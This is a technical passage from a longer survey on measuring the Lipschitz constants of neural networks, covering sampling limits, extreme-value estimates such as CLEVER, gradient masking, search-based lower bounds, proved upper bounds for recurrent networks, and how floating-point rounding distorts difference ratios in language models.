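These ratios measure how the output changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. The theorems require a measure of how the output changes when the weights change and the input stays fixed. The two can differ greatly. For example, the function f(x) = 0.02x + 1000θ, with input x and weight θ, has a ratio of 0.02 in x and 1,000 in θ. A direct test would hold the examples fixed and compare the outputs and derivatives at pairs of weight vectors.

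The largest ratio is a lower estimate because it is a maximum over a sample, although Rahimi Afzal and colleagues label it an upper bound. The sample appears to matter more than the distance from the pretrained weights. Moving the weights raised the largest ratio by less than 2 per cent, but the two values at the pretrained weights differ by 43 per cent. The two rows differ in which layers were trainable, but that alone shouldn't affect the model before its weights move. The most likely explanation is the choice of pairs, though differences in the two models' setup could also contribute.

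The small effect of moving the weights is also weak evidence about fine-tuning. The trainable part in the 1,000-pair experiment has about 37,000 weights, and a random direction in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular one. Its component along the direction of training is typically about 1/190 of its length. Testing models sampled along the training path would be more relevant.

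### The smallest ratio

Some arguments need distinct states to stay apart, so they depend on the smallest difference ratio instead of the largest. A map is co-Lipschitz with constant c > 0 if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ c‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain.

Such a map never merges two states, and knowing its output to within a small error determines the input to within a proportional error. Spotorno and colleagues give a similar lower limit on distance, guaranteeing that an accurate predictor keeps situations with different futures apart in latent space.

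Sampling errs in the opposite direction for the co-Lipschitz constant c. The smallest ratio in a record is at least as large as the true c, so the map can look better at separating states than it is. The MNIST1D networks, for example, turn 40 numbers into ten scores, so at any state inside a linear piece there are at least 30 independent directions in which a small move leaves every score unchanged. The true c is therefore zero on any region that contains such a piece, yet the smallest ratio between recorded signals is positive as long as no two signals receive identical scores.

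If every pair of prompts on a list is compared, a positive smallest ratio still shows that the language model gave each of those prompts a distinct internal vector. A prompt outside the list could have the same vector as one of them.

### What a measurement has to report

Readers can interpret a measured Jacobian norm or difference ratio only if the report also states the following.

- The states: which data they come from, how the engineer selected them, and whether the network was trained on them.
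- The norms for input and output distances.
- The layers at which the measured map begins and ends. Khromov and Singh found that measuring a classifier's probabilities instead of its raw scores, which only adds a softmax at the end, made the value dramatically smaller.
- The scale of the states. Before computing the ResNet50 norms, Khromov and Singh divided colour values by about 0.225, as is usual for ImageNet. For colour values between 0 and 1, the same network's norms are about 4.4 times as large. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues describe their inputs only as feature points, so a ratio of 0.02 can't be called large or small.
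- The number of states or pairs, preferably with the maximum for smaller subsets, which shows whether it was still rising.
- The maximum as well as the mean and any percentiles, which show whether the steep states are common or rare.

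## Searching for a steeper slope than the sample shows

In this section, a state is an input to the network. For a recurrent network, it is the whole input sequence and the starting memory. The largest slope in a sample of states can't exceed the true maximum and usually falls below it. An engineer can try to estimate the shortfall statistically or search for a state where the slope is steeper.

### Why the shortfall grows with dimension

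*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) studies algorithms that look for the highest value of an unknown function. One of these algorithms needs a Lipschitz constant, which it estimates from the steepest slope between any two of a set of random points.

Let Γ be the probability that the ratio for one random pair exceeds a given level. Since t points can form t/2 separate pairs, the chance that at least one ratio exceeds the level is at least

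1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2).

If Γ is 1 per cent, 600 points give a 95 per cent chance of success, but if Γ is one in a million, the same chance takes about 6 million points. An engineer can't work out how many points are enough, because Γ depends on the function under study.

The raw maximum may keep rising without ever reaching the constant, so Malherbe and Vayatis round it up to the next value on a fixed scale, such as the powers of 1.1. The steep sigmoid's constant, 250, lies between the powers 228.8 and 251.6. The 1,001-state grid gave a ratio of 231, which rounds up to 251.6, a valid constant because it exceeds 250. The 101-state grid gave 50, which rounds up to only 55. A coarser scale could make up for a larger shortfall, but it could also overshoot the constant by more.

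Malherbe and Vayatis show that, for any real-valued function with Lipschitz constant at most k on the d-dimensional unit cube, the slope between two random points exceeds s·k with probability at most 5·exp(−c·d·s²), where c is a fixed positive number. The number of random points needed to get close to k therefore grows exponentially with d.

Even a linear function shows the problem. The function f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d has Lipschitz constant 1 and is equally steep everywhere. But two random points in the cube usually differ in a direction nearly perpendicular to the direction in which f rises, so their difference ratio is typically about 1/√d, or 0.04 for d = 600. The largest ratio among 8 million independent pairs would still be only about 0.2.

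Computing the Jacobian norm solves this part of the problem because it covers every direction at once. For the linear function, a single derivative gives the exact constant. But the norm doesn't help find a steep region that occupies little of the domain. A region that spans half the range of every coordinate fills about 0.1 per cent of a 10-dimensional cube, and a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of a 64-dimensional one.

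### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose an engineer tests a proposed constant L on n independent random draws and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1 per cent for n = 3,000.

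The rule also works when L is the largest slope in the sample. The chance that all n draws miss the steepest fraction p of the distribution is again (1 − p)ⁿ. So with 95 per cent confidence, less than about 3/n of future draws will exceed the sample maximum.

The rule of three requires independent draws. A record of 4,000 states contains about 8 million pairs, but at most 2,000 of them can be chosen without using a state twice. If the states are independent, the rule supports a violation rate below 0.15 per cent (3 divided by 2,000), not below 0.00004 per cent (3 divided by 8 million). Successive states of one run usually depend on each other, so a record of a few long runs supports only a weaker bound. The rule also applies only to future draws from the same distribution.

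A sample with no violations doesn't limit how steep the function can be elsewhere. Suppose a sigmoid has a gain of one million instead of 1,000. Its slope exceeds 5 on only 0.0024 per cent of the interval from 0 to 1. If an engineer computes the derivative at 3,000 random points, there is a 93 per cent chance that every value is below 5. The engineer would then be correct to conclude that the violation rate for L = 5 is below 0.1 per cent, even though the Lipschitz constant is 250,000. Someone trying to mislead the network can target the steep part instead of choosing points at random.

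### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

The way sample maxima vary can indicate how far they are from the true maximum. Suppose the slopes in some region are evenly distributed between 0 and 10. The largest of 9 random slopes averages 9, and the largest of 19 averages 9.5. Roughly doubling the sample halves the average distance to 10, so someone who knew this pattern could calculate the true maximum without observing it.

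Extreme value theory extends this idea to other distributions. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If the distribution of this maximum settles down to a limit that isn't a single fixed value, the limit belongs to one of three families. Only one family, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end:

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

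The endpoint a is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The number b sets the scale, and c determines how quickly the maxima approach a. Doubling the number of draws divides the typical distance between the maximum and a by 2^(1/c). In the example with evenly distributed slopes, c = 1.

G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang applied this method in 1996 to functions of one variable, using the slopes between pairs of points. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adapted it to image classifiers by using gradients instead of these slopes. Their CLEVER score estimates how much an image has to change before the classifier can label it differently.

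Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class. If g has Lipschitz constant L in a ball around the image x₀, no perturbation within the ball that is shorter than g(x₀)/L can make the other class win. Weng and colleagues estimate L as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the norm of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
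2. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima, called block maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the block maxima and take its endpoint as the estimate of L.
4. Divide g(x₀) by the estimate. The CLEVER score is the result, or 5 if the result is larger.

An estimate of L that is too low makes the CLEVER score too high, so the network looks more robust than it is. An attack, a search for a small perturbation that changes the label, can expose this error. If an attack succeeds at distance r, g falls from g(x₀) to zero or below, so its slope between the two inputs is at least g(x₀)/r. When r is smaller than the CLEVER score, this slope is steeper than the estimate of L allows, so the estimate is too low.

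The table gives average Euclidean distances for some of the networks that Weng and colleagues tested on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each attack targeted the class with either the lowest or the second-highest predicted probability.

| Network | Target class | Successful attack | CLEVER score | Wood and Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | least likely | 2.38 | 1.26 | 9.95 |
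| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | least likely | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.63 |
| MNIST, 7 layers with bounded ReLU | least likely | 2.35 | 3.31 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.26 | 0.60 | 4.95 |

Wood and Zhang's method overestimated the safe distance in every row, by a factor of 3 to 22. It uses slopes between pairs, which tend to be far too low in high dimensions, as the linear function shows. CLEVER did better, but in the last two rows its average estimate is higher than the distance at which attacks succeeded, so it must have underestimated the Lipschitz constant for at least some of those images.

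Weng and colleagues also compared the CLEVER score with the Euclidean distance of a successful attack, image by image, for three large classifiers trained on ImageNet. When the attack targeted the least likely class, the score exceeded the distance for 4 per cent of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 25 per cent on Inception-v3. They note that the difference was fairly small in these cases. The score may be good enough for ranking networks, but it doesn't guarantee that attacks within that distance will fail.

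A CLEVER score below the attack distance doesn't confirm the estimate of L either. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope anywhere in a ball of radius 5 and applies it to perturbations that may be thirty times shorter. An image can therefore be much more robust than the score implies, so the score can fall below the attack distance even when L is underestimated.

The statistical support for the fit is also limited. Weng and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test, which failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all images. But the test compares the fitted curve with the observed maxima, and many curves with different endpoints can fit those about equally well. The test is also lenient because the three parameters were fitted to the same data.

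The endpoint is harder to locate in high dimensions. If the gradient norm has a single smooth peak inside the d-dimensional ball, the chance that a random draw gives a norm within a small distance s of the peak value is proportional to s^(d/2), so c = d/2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which gives c = 1,536. Doubling the number of draws then shrinks the gap between the largest sampled norm and the endpoint by only 0.05 per cent. A network may be sensitive to far fewer directions than this, which would make the endpoint easier to locate, but nobody knows the effective number in advance.

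A ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear piece, so it takes only finitely many values. With enough draws, the block maximum almost always equals the largest of these values, and the theorem provides no curve to fit. The reverse Weibull distribution can still be a convenient approximation for blocks of 1,024 points, but the theorem doesn't justify relying on its endpoint.

An engineer could apply the same fit to a control system, using recorded transitions from one state and control input to the next state. The theorem assumes independent draws, so the pairs would have to come from separate runs. The endpoint would apply only to the conditions under which the system was recorded.

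### The dispute over gradient masking

Ian Goodfellow objected that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness. A network masks its gradients if they are zero or misleading even though nearby inputs produce different outputs. Some defences mask gradients deliberately because many attacks follow the gradient.

For example, rounding the pixel values before they enter the network makes the gradient zero at almost every point. All the block maxima are then zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is zero and the CLEVER score takes its highest possible value, which was 5 in the experiments. Yet a small perturbation can push many pixels across a rounding boundary and change the label.

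Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, responded with a way to handle masking in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They combine the score with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The network still applies the rounding when it computes its output, but for the gradient, the software replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly, such as one that returns its input unchanged. They demonstrate the technique on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier and describe the result as the network's intrinsic robustness.

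This answers the objection when the evaluator knows about the masking step and can replace it. The resulting estimate describes the smoother substitute. The original map has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the rounding boundaries.

Replacing a step also doesn't help when the masking comes from a smooth function that is flat almost everywhere, like the steep sigmoid. If the steep part occupies a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional ball, gradients at 512,000 random points can all miss it, and the fit then extrapolates from the flat part alone.

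Weng and colleagues also introduce a second-order CLEVER score, based on a new robustness guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers. The guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks, which are not twice differentiable. Like the original score, the second-order score is an estimate because it relies on extreme value theory.

### Climbing the difference ratio

Khromov and Singh looked beyond their sample by averaging pairs of inputs, but they chose those averages without regard to where the network was steep. Gradient ascent uses each measurement to decide where to look next. The search starts with a visited state x and a small perturbation δ, and computes the ratio

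‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

Automatic differentiation gives the direction in which changing δ raises this ratio fastest. The search moves δ a little in that direction, shortens δ if it exceeds the allowed radius, and repeats. Every ratio comes from an actual pair of inputs, so in exact arithmetic the highest one is a valid lower estimate, even if the search performs badly.

The result of gradient ascent depends on the starting point and the radius. Suppose the visited state is 0.4 on the steep sigmoid and the perturbed input starts at 0.41. The function is so flat there that the gradient of the ratio is below 10⁻³⁴, and an ordinary step hardly moves the input. Gradient ascent is therefore vulnerable to masking too. If the perturbed input starts at 0.6, on the other side of the steep part, the ratio is 5, and the search can raise it to about 9.5 by moving the input left to near 0.505.

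The ratio can't go higher while the visited state stays at 0.4, because the average slope between the two inputs includes the flat stretch from 0.4 to the steep part. If the search can move both inputs, it can bring them close together around 0.5 and approach the true constant, 250. A search that fixes one input at a visited state is enough for an argument about perturbing visited states, but not for one that compares any two states in a region.

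### A search around the states of an image generator

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on image generators assumes that one Lipschitz constant L holds however large the problem becomes. They used such a search to test this assumption on a model that solves line-tracing puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to colour five long lines that cross one another over m stages.

The model generates its solution in 50 steps. At each step, it takes the current noisy image and an encoded picture of the puzzle, and returns a velocity, which is how the image should change. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the noisy image and the encoded puzzle together, and divided the largest change in any output coordinate by the largest change in any input coordinate. They ran the search at all 50 steps with radii of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. For each puzzle length from 1 to 50 stages, they used 30 trajectories from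 puzzles held out of training, which gives 1,500 visited states per length.

The highest ratio rose with puzzle length up to about 30 stages, then levelled off at around 400. The maximum over all lengths was 580.

The result is some evidence against steady growth. A slope near visited states that grew in proportion to puzzle length would rise by two thirds between 30 and 50 stages, and a search of consistent quality should detect that. The perturbation radii don't explain the levelling off. The largest velocity observed was below 10, so two outputs differ by less than 20, and a perturbation of 0.003 could have produced a ratio of up to about 6,700.

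But the search may work less well on longer puzzles, which have more places where a small change could matter. If it finds a smaller share of those places, the true maximum could keep growing while the highest ratio found stays near 400. Zhang and colleagues state that their estimates aren't certified upper bounds.

The number of trajectories is also small. If the highest search result from 30 independent trajectories is 400, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 10 per cent of new trajectories of that length would exceed it. The theorem also assumes that L holds for all inputs the model can represent, including images that never occur while it solves a puzzle, but the search covered only inputs near visited states, and no puzzle had more than 50 stages.

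Even if 400 were the true constant, it would make the theorem's method impractical. The number of rounds that replace the sampling steps is proportional to L, so at L = 400 the method saves nothing on a 50-step sampler unless the factor of proportionality is below 1/8. The proof also needs numbers with at least log₂K + 1.44L + c₀ binary digits after the point, where K is the number of sampling steps and c₀ depends on the size of the outputs. For L = 400, the middle term alone is about 577 digits, while the common 32-bit format stores 23. These figures don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit of ever larger problems, where the number of digits can grow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are relatively large and the Lipschitz condition fairly strong.

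A separate experiment supports the paper's practical conclusion that extra sampling steps don't help an ordinary model reason further. On puzzles with 50 stages, a model of this kind coloured an average of 7.66 stages correctly before its first error when it used 6 steps, and the average stayed below 8 with up to 50 steps. This result doesn't depend on the value of L, but it can't show that a Lipschitz limit causes the plateau.

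### Using a search and a proof together

The true Lipschitz constant lies between the highest ratio that a search finds and a proved upper bound. When these two values are close, they narrow the constant to a small range, even if the search was not known to be thorough or the bound to be tight.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, made this comparison for 100 small recurrent networks that they trained to predict the water levels in three simulated tanks from the inflows. A recurrent network updates its memory at each time step. The map they studied takes the whole inflow sequence and the starting memory as input and gives the prediction at the last step as output.

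Hamelbeck and Schiffer's measure uses only the last prediction because including later inputs in the distance makes early outputs look less sensitive than they are. Suppose the inputs at two steps change by 4 and 3, and the outputs change by 5 and 0. Comparing the whole sequences gives a ratio of 5/5 = 1. But the first output can't depend on the second input, so its sensitivity is 5/4 = 1.25. To cover a whole sequence, they compute a bound for the last output at each possible length and take the largest.

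They obtained three values for every length from 1 to 100:

- a lower estimate from 10 million random input sequences, each paired with a slightly perturbed copy;
- a lower estimate from gradient ascent, which could change both the sequence and the perturbation, and kept the best result from five random starts;
- a proved upper bound from a semidefinite program, adapted from LipSDP to a recurrent network written out as one layer per time step.

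Random sampling always gave a lower value than gradient ascent, and the difference grew with the length of the sequence. Hamelbeck and Schiffer warn that the sampled values could make a network look less sensitive than it is. In the worst pairs that gradient ascent found for 100-step sequences, the two inputs differed only near the end, where a change can still affect the last prediction. Random sampling is unlikely to find such pairs because a random perturbation spreads over all 100 steps, so the part in the last 10 steps has only about 32 per cent of the total norm. The perturbation is also unlikely to point in the most sensitive direction.

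At length 1, the average upper bound over the 100 networks was less than 1 per cent above the average result of the search. The search gives a lower bound, so the two figures together locate the average Lipschitz constant to within 1 per cent.

For long sequences, the upper bound was about 30 per cent above the steepest slope the search found. If the search finds a slope of 1.0, the true constant could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think the difference comes mainly from the upper bound, because small overestimates accumulate over the steps. This is plausible, but a longer sequence also gives the search more variables to optimize, and five starts may not be enough to find the steepest slope. More starts could raise the lower estimate, and a tighter relaxation could lower the upper bound.

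Limiting the inputs to values between −1 and 1 lowered the upper bound by only 1.1 per cent on average. The search results hardly changed either, which suggests that the networks were steepest within that range.

Both the upper bound and the search result fell over the first few steps and then levelled off. This is much stronger evidence than the levelling off in the line-tracing study, because a proved bound that stays level rules out growth above it at the lengths tested. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also trained the networks until the norm of the matrix that carries the memory forward was below 1. The effect of any one input therefore shrinks at each later step, which guarantees a finite constant for sequences of any length.

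A search can also test whether a bound built into an architecture is tight. In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) designed a network with several recurrent layers whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen limit, whatever values its trainable parameters take. They set the limit to 1 and used gradient ascent to look for the largest Jacobian norm. With up to eight layers, every search reached a norm between 0.996 and 1.000.

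This search could change the network's parameters as well as its inputs. It found networks with this architecture that almost reach the limit, so a bound proved for all such networks could hardly be lower than 1. It doesn't measure the Lipschitz constant of any particular trained network, which can be much lower.

A second experiment by Yoshino and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. They trained three networks to imitate a simple system with memory:

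xₜ = αxₜ₋₁ + uₜ, yₜ = tanh(xₜ),

where u is the input and y the output. The system's Lipschitz constant is close to 1/(1 − α) for long sequences. All three networks had a built-in limit of 10.

| α | Constant of the system | Built-in limit | Largest Jacobian norm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 |

For α = 0.1, the measurement and the limit allow any constant from 1.1 to 10. The network imitated the system very accurately, so the constant is probably near 1.1, but neither the measurement nor the limit proves it.

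For α = 0.9, the measured value is well below the system's constant. The network may be less steep than the system, or the measurement may have missed the network's steepest point. The system is steepest when x stays near zero, because tanh has a slope of 1 there. Random inputs with a variance of 1 typically push x to about ±2.3, where the slope is only 0.04. Measuring at typical inputs would therefore understate the constant even for a perfect copy of the system, but a search started from an all-zero input would find it immediately.

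## Rerunning the same input, unchanged and slightly perturbed

A difference ratio is a valid lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant only in exact arithmetic. Computers round nearly every operation, so the computed ratio for two very close states can be far above the true constant. An engineer can find out how much rounding contributes by running the network again on the same input, first unchanged and then slightly perturbed.

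In this section, a state is the list of token vectors that enters a language model or, where stated, a layer's activations. The ideal map is the function that the weights define in exact arithmetic. The program is the software that computes this function with rounding.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers store numbers with a fixed count of binary digits. The table lists the common formats.

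| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| FP32 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 |

Language models usually run in BF16 or FP16 to save memory and time.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The first two add up to 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. But 0.0016 + 1 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same result for these three numbers, though not for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

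A transformer adds up thousands of products for each entry of a matrix multiplication, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides the work among many threads. The order of addition can depend on the type and number of GPUs, the kernel (the low-level routine that carries out the operation), and the batch size (the number of inputs the model processes together). The same prompt can therefore give a different output when the server processes more prompts alongside it.

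If all these settings stay the same, the output may repeat exactly. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that repeated runs in one format were identical to the last bit. Such runs match because the program makes the same rounding errors each time. To expose the errors, the engineer has to change the order of addition or the number format. Switching TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, from BF16 to FP16 changed its final hidden state by about 1.1 per cent of the vector's length. In another comparison, changing the batch size from 1 to 8 within one format had a similar effect, about 1.3 per cent.

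### How rounding distorts the difference ratio

Suppose the engineer runs the program at a state x and at x + εv, where v is a direction of length 1 and ε is the scale of the perturbation. The measured output difference has two parts:

- the difference between the two ideal outputs, which has length Jε if J is the ideal map's difference ratio for this pair;
- the difference between the two rounding errors, which has length at most η.

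The measured ratio is therefore at most

J + η/ε.

For J = 5 and η = 10⁻⁵, this gives:

| Scale ε | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5.001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,005 |

Rounding can also lower the ratio. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the measured value could be anything from 0 to 15. A gradient-ascent search that can shorten its perturbation may maximise η/ε instead of the slope.

The number η is the rounding floor. An output difference smaller than η gives no information about the slope of the ideal map, so ε has to be well above η/J, which is 2 × 10⁻⁶ in this example. But if ε is too large, the ratio can miss a short steep stretch.

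### The test, step by step

The full test needs the weights and enough access to the program to change its internal states.

1. Record the inputs, states and output tokens exactly, along with the number format, the GPU type and count, the batch size and the software versions.
2. Run the model again on each unchanged input, first with the same settings and then with a different batch size, GPU count or number format. The largest output difference is the measured rounding floor.
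3. In every rerun, feed the recorded output tokens back in instead of letting the model choose new ones. The states at each position then remain comparable.
4. Perturb one state at scales from about 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰. Use several random directions and the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, which power iteration finds.
5. Divide each output difference by the distance between the two inputs as the computer stored them, because rounding may have altered or erased the perturbation.
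6. Plot the ratio against the scale, with a separate curve for each direction.
7. Repeat the test on held-out inputs, which played no part in choosing the proposed constant L.

A proposed Lipschitz constant L fails if perturbing an input by ε changes the output by more than Lε + η, where η is the largest rounding difference measured so far. For L = 5 and η = 10⁻⁵, the limit at ε = 10⁻² is 0.05001, so an output difference of 0.06 refutes L. At ε = 10⁻⁸, a difference of 10⁻⁵ doesn't refute L, even though it is 1,000 times ε, because rounding alone could produce it. Larger rounding differences than η may still occur, so the engineer should repeat any narrow failure in higher precision.

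An output difference that stays the same size while the perturbation ε shrinks would be evidence against every practical L, because the ratio of the difference to ε grows like 1/ε. Rounding error produces the same pattern. Higher precision distinguishes it from a true jump, such as a switch between two experts. FP64 has 29 more binary digits of precision than FP32, so it typically reduces rounding error by a factor of about 500 million, but it doesn't shrink a true jump.

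If the curves level off above the rounding floor and held-out inputs give similar values, the results are consistent with the assumption. The slope could still be steeper at states the engineer didn't test.

Running a whole model in FP32 or FP64 can require too much memory. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each matrix multiplication. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and its outputs are almost as reproducible.

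A plot against scale shows more than a summary number. Evans and colleagues, whose decoding method relies on a Lipschitz assumption about next-token distributions, report a fitted slope of about 0.04 and a 95th-percentile ratio of about 1.5. They call this direct empirical support for the assumption, but neither number is a maximum. The 95th percentile is about 37 times the fitted slope. Some ratios above it might come from rounding, but only a comparison with the rounding floor could show this.

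### Three regimes in two language models

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured difference ratios down to perturbations far smaller than the gaps between FP32 numbers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPUs and GPT-OSS-20B on a CPU. They perturbed the input embeddings and measured the change in the last hidden state, before the model converts it into token scores, so the choice of token does not affect the ratios.

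For the prompt "The capital of France is", they computed the directions that the Jacobian stretches most and least. The strongest direction has a stretching factor of 615.3, the 50th has 31.1, and the last of the 4,096 has about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The response to a perturbation depended on its scale:

- In the signal-dominated regime, for example at ε = 0.1, directions with larger stretching factors produced larger output changes, broadly as the Jacobian predicts.
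- In the rounding-dominated regime, which Islam and colleagues call chaotic, the direction hardly mattered. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the strongest and weakest directions, single coordinates and a random direction all produced similar, very large ratios.
- In the constant regime, at still smaller scales, the output didn't change by a single bit, so the ratio was zero.

The formula J + η/ε accounts for the first two regimes. If η is 10⁻⁴, the rounding term η/ε is 0.001 at ε = 0.1 and one million at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. At the smaller ε, the rounding term is much larger than any J between 0 and 615, so the sum is nearly the same in all directions.

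The constant regime begins when the perturbation is small enough for rounding to remove it. Islam and colleagues measured the largest perturbation that left the output unchanged along each of the 4,096 directions. Its size averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and showed no clear relation to the stretching factor. This would be expected if perturbations are lost mainly at the input, where they disappear when every coordinate rounds back to its stored value. That rounding depends on the size of the coordinates, not on the slope of the network.

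Islam and colleagues describe the change from the constant regime to the rounding-dominated regime as an avalanche in the early layers, where a perturbation either vanishes or grows rapidly. A likely mechanism is that one changed bit makes many later sums round differently, so the difference soon reaches the size of ordinary rounding error, however small it was at first.

They also moved the input in tiny steps along a sensitive direction and computed the ratio for each step:

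| Model | Prompts | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Largest drift of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from TruthfulQA | 8.84 × 10⁶ | 0 | 0.0146 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from AdvBench | 3.78 × 10⁶ | 0 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 from TruthfulQA | 2.63 × 10⁵ | 0 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 from AdvBench | 6.76 × 10⁵ | 0 | 0.0003 |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and AdvBench is a set of harmful requests. A median of zero means at least half of the steps left the output unchanged. The mean is large because a few steps made the output jump, and the calculation divides each jump by the tiny size of the step. When Islam and colleagues added up the changes, the running total stayed flat for long stretches and rose suddenly between them.

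A median ratio of zero and a few huge ratios don't by themselves show that a network is unstable. For example, if a program returns its input number unchanged and the input moves in steps 1,000 times smaller than the gap between adjacent stored numbers, 999 out of 1,000 steps leave the output unchanged and one moves it by a whole gap. The median ratio is 0 and the largest is 1,000, but the mean is 1, the true slope.

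The mean is therefore more informative, and Llama's is too high to be explained by input rounding alone. The 4,096 coordinates of an input vector can round one at a time, which could raise the mean to about 2·√4096 = 128 times the slope, or about 79,000 for a slope of 615. Llama's means are roughly 50 and 110 times that figure. Unless the other prompts were much steeper than the one about France, most of the excess must come from rounding inside the network.

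### The ideal map and the program

Islam and colleagues state that their observation is not a claim about the ideal map's condition number, which here means its slope in the limit as perturbations shrink to zero. The program has no such limit because it accepts only finitely many inputs. For the same reason, it always has a Lipschitz constant, but that constant may be too large to be useful.

Their results are what one would expect if the ideal map had a moderate slope near the tested prompt. They repeated the measurement in BF16 and FP64 and found the same regimes, at a coarser scale in BF16 and a much finer one in FP64. They conclude that higher precision moves the boundaries between regimes without removing the instability. This is true of the program, since every format has a rounding floor. But a jump in the ideal map would occur in every format, so the shift in the boundaries suggests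 that rounding causes the instability.

A second experiment reduced the rounding noise by averaging. Islam and colleagues added random perturbations of about 10⁻⁹ to both inputs of a pair, averaged the outputs for each input over n runs, and computed the ratio from the averages. Without averaging, the ratio was above 900, higher than the largest stretching factor of 615.3. With 10 runs it fell to about 600, and it stayed close to that with up to 4,000 runs.

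Random noise would inflate the measured slope, and averaging repeated runs would reduce this effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noise is nearly perpendicular to the true change, so their squares roughly add. If the true slope is 600 and the reading is 900, the noise term is √(900² − 600²), or about 670. Averaging 10 runs divides the noise by √10 and lowers the reading to 636, and averaging 100 runs lowers it to 604. Averaging would not remove a true jump between the two inputs, provided the inputs were farther apart than the added noise.

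The averaging result covers one prompt and gives no upper bound on the slope elsewhere. It also doesn't carry over to GPT-OSS-20B, whose ideal map jumps wherever its router switches between experts.

The study does rule out a small Lipschitz constant for the program at all scales. What can hold is the weaker condition

‖f̂(x) − f̂(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ + η,

where f̂ is the program, L is a constant for the ideal map and η is the rounding floor. An argument that tolerates a fixed error of η can use this condition. An argument that needs arbitrarily close states to have arbitrarily close outputs applies only to the ideal map.

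### When the output is a choice of token

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in a language model's input can shift their scores enough to reverse the order and change the text. The map from states to tokens is therefore discontinuous, even if the map from states to scores is Lipschitz.

Du, Khan and colleagues state that rounding changes the chosen token if and only if it raises another token's score, relative to the top token's, by more than the top token's lead over that token. Suppose the scores are 10.00 and 9.98, a lead of 0.02. If rounding lowers the first by 0.010 and raises the second by 0.015, the relative change is 0.025, which exceeds the lead, so the second token is chosen. If rounding raises both scores by 1, the choice stays the same.

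Islam and colleagues adjusted an input to Llama until the model's top two tokens were nearly tied, then mapped the top token as they varied the input over square grids 2 × 10⁻⁸ wide, with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. The top token differed in 15 to 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring grid points. Each map had between 779 and 866 separate regions, whereas a smooth boundary would divide such a small square into two.

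Rounding is enough to explain these maps. The corners of the square are about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ from its centre, so with a slope of 615, moving from the centre to a corner would change the hidden state by less than 10⁻⁵, while the output drifts in the table are at least 10⁻⁴. Rounding noise therefore largely determines which token ranks first in these maps. It is much less likely to change most token choices. In the step-by-step experiment, the top token's average lead was between 0.5 and 1 and hardly changed across the steps.

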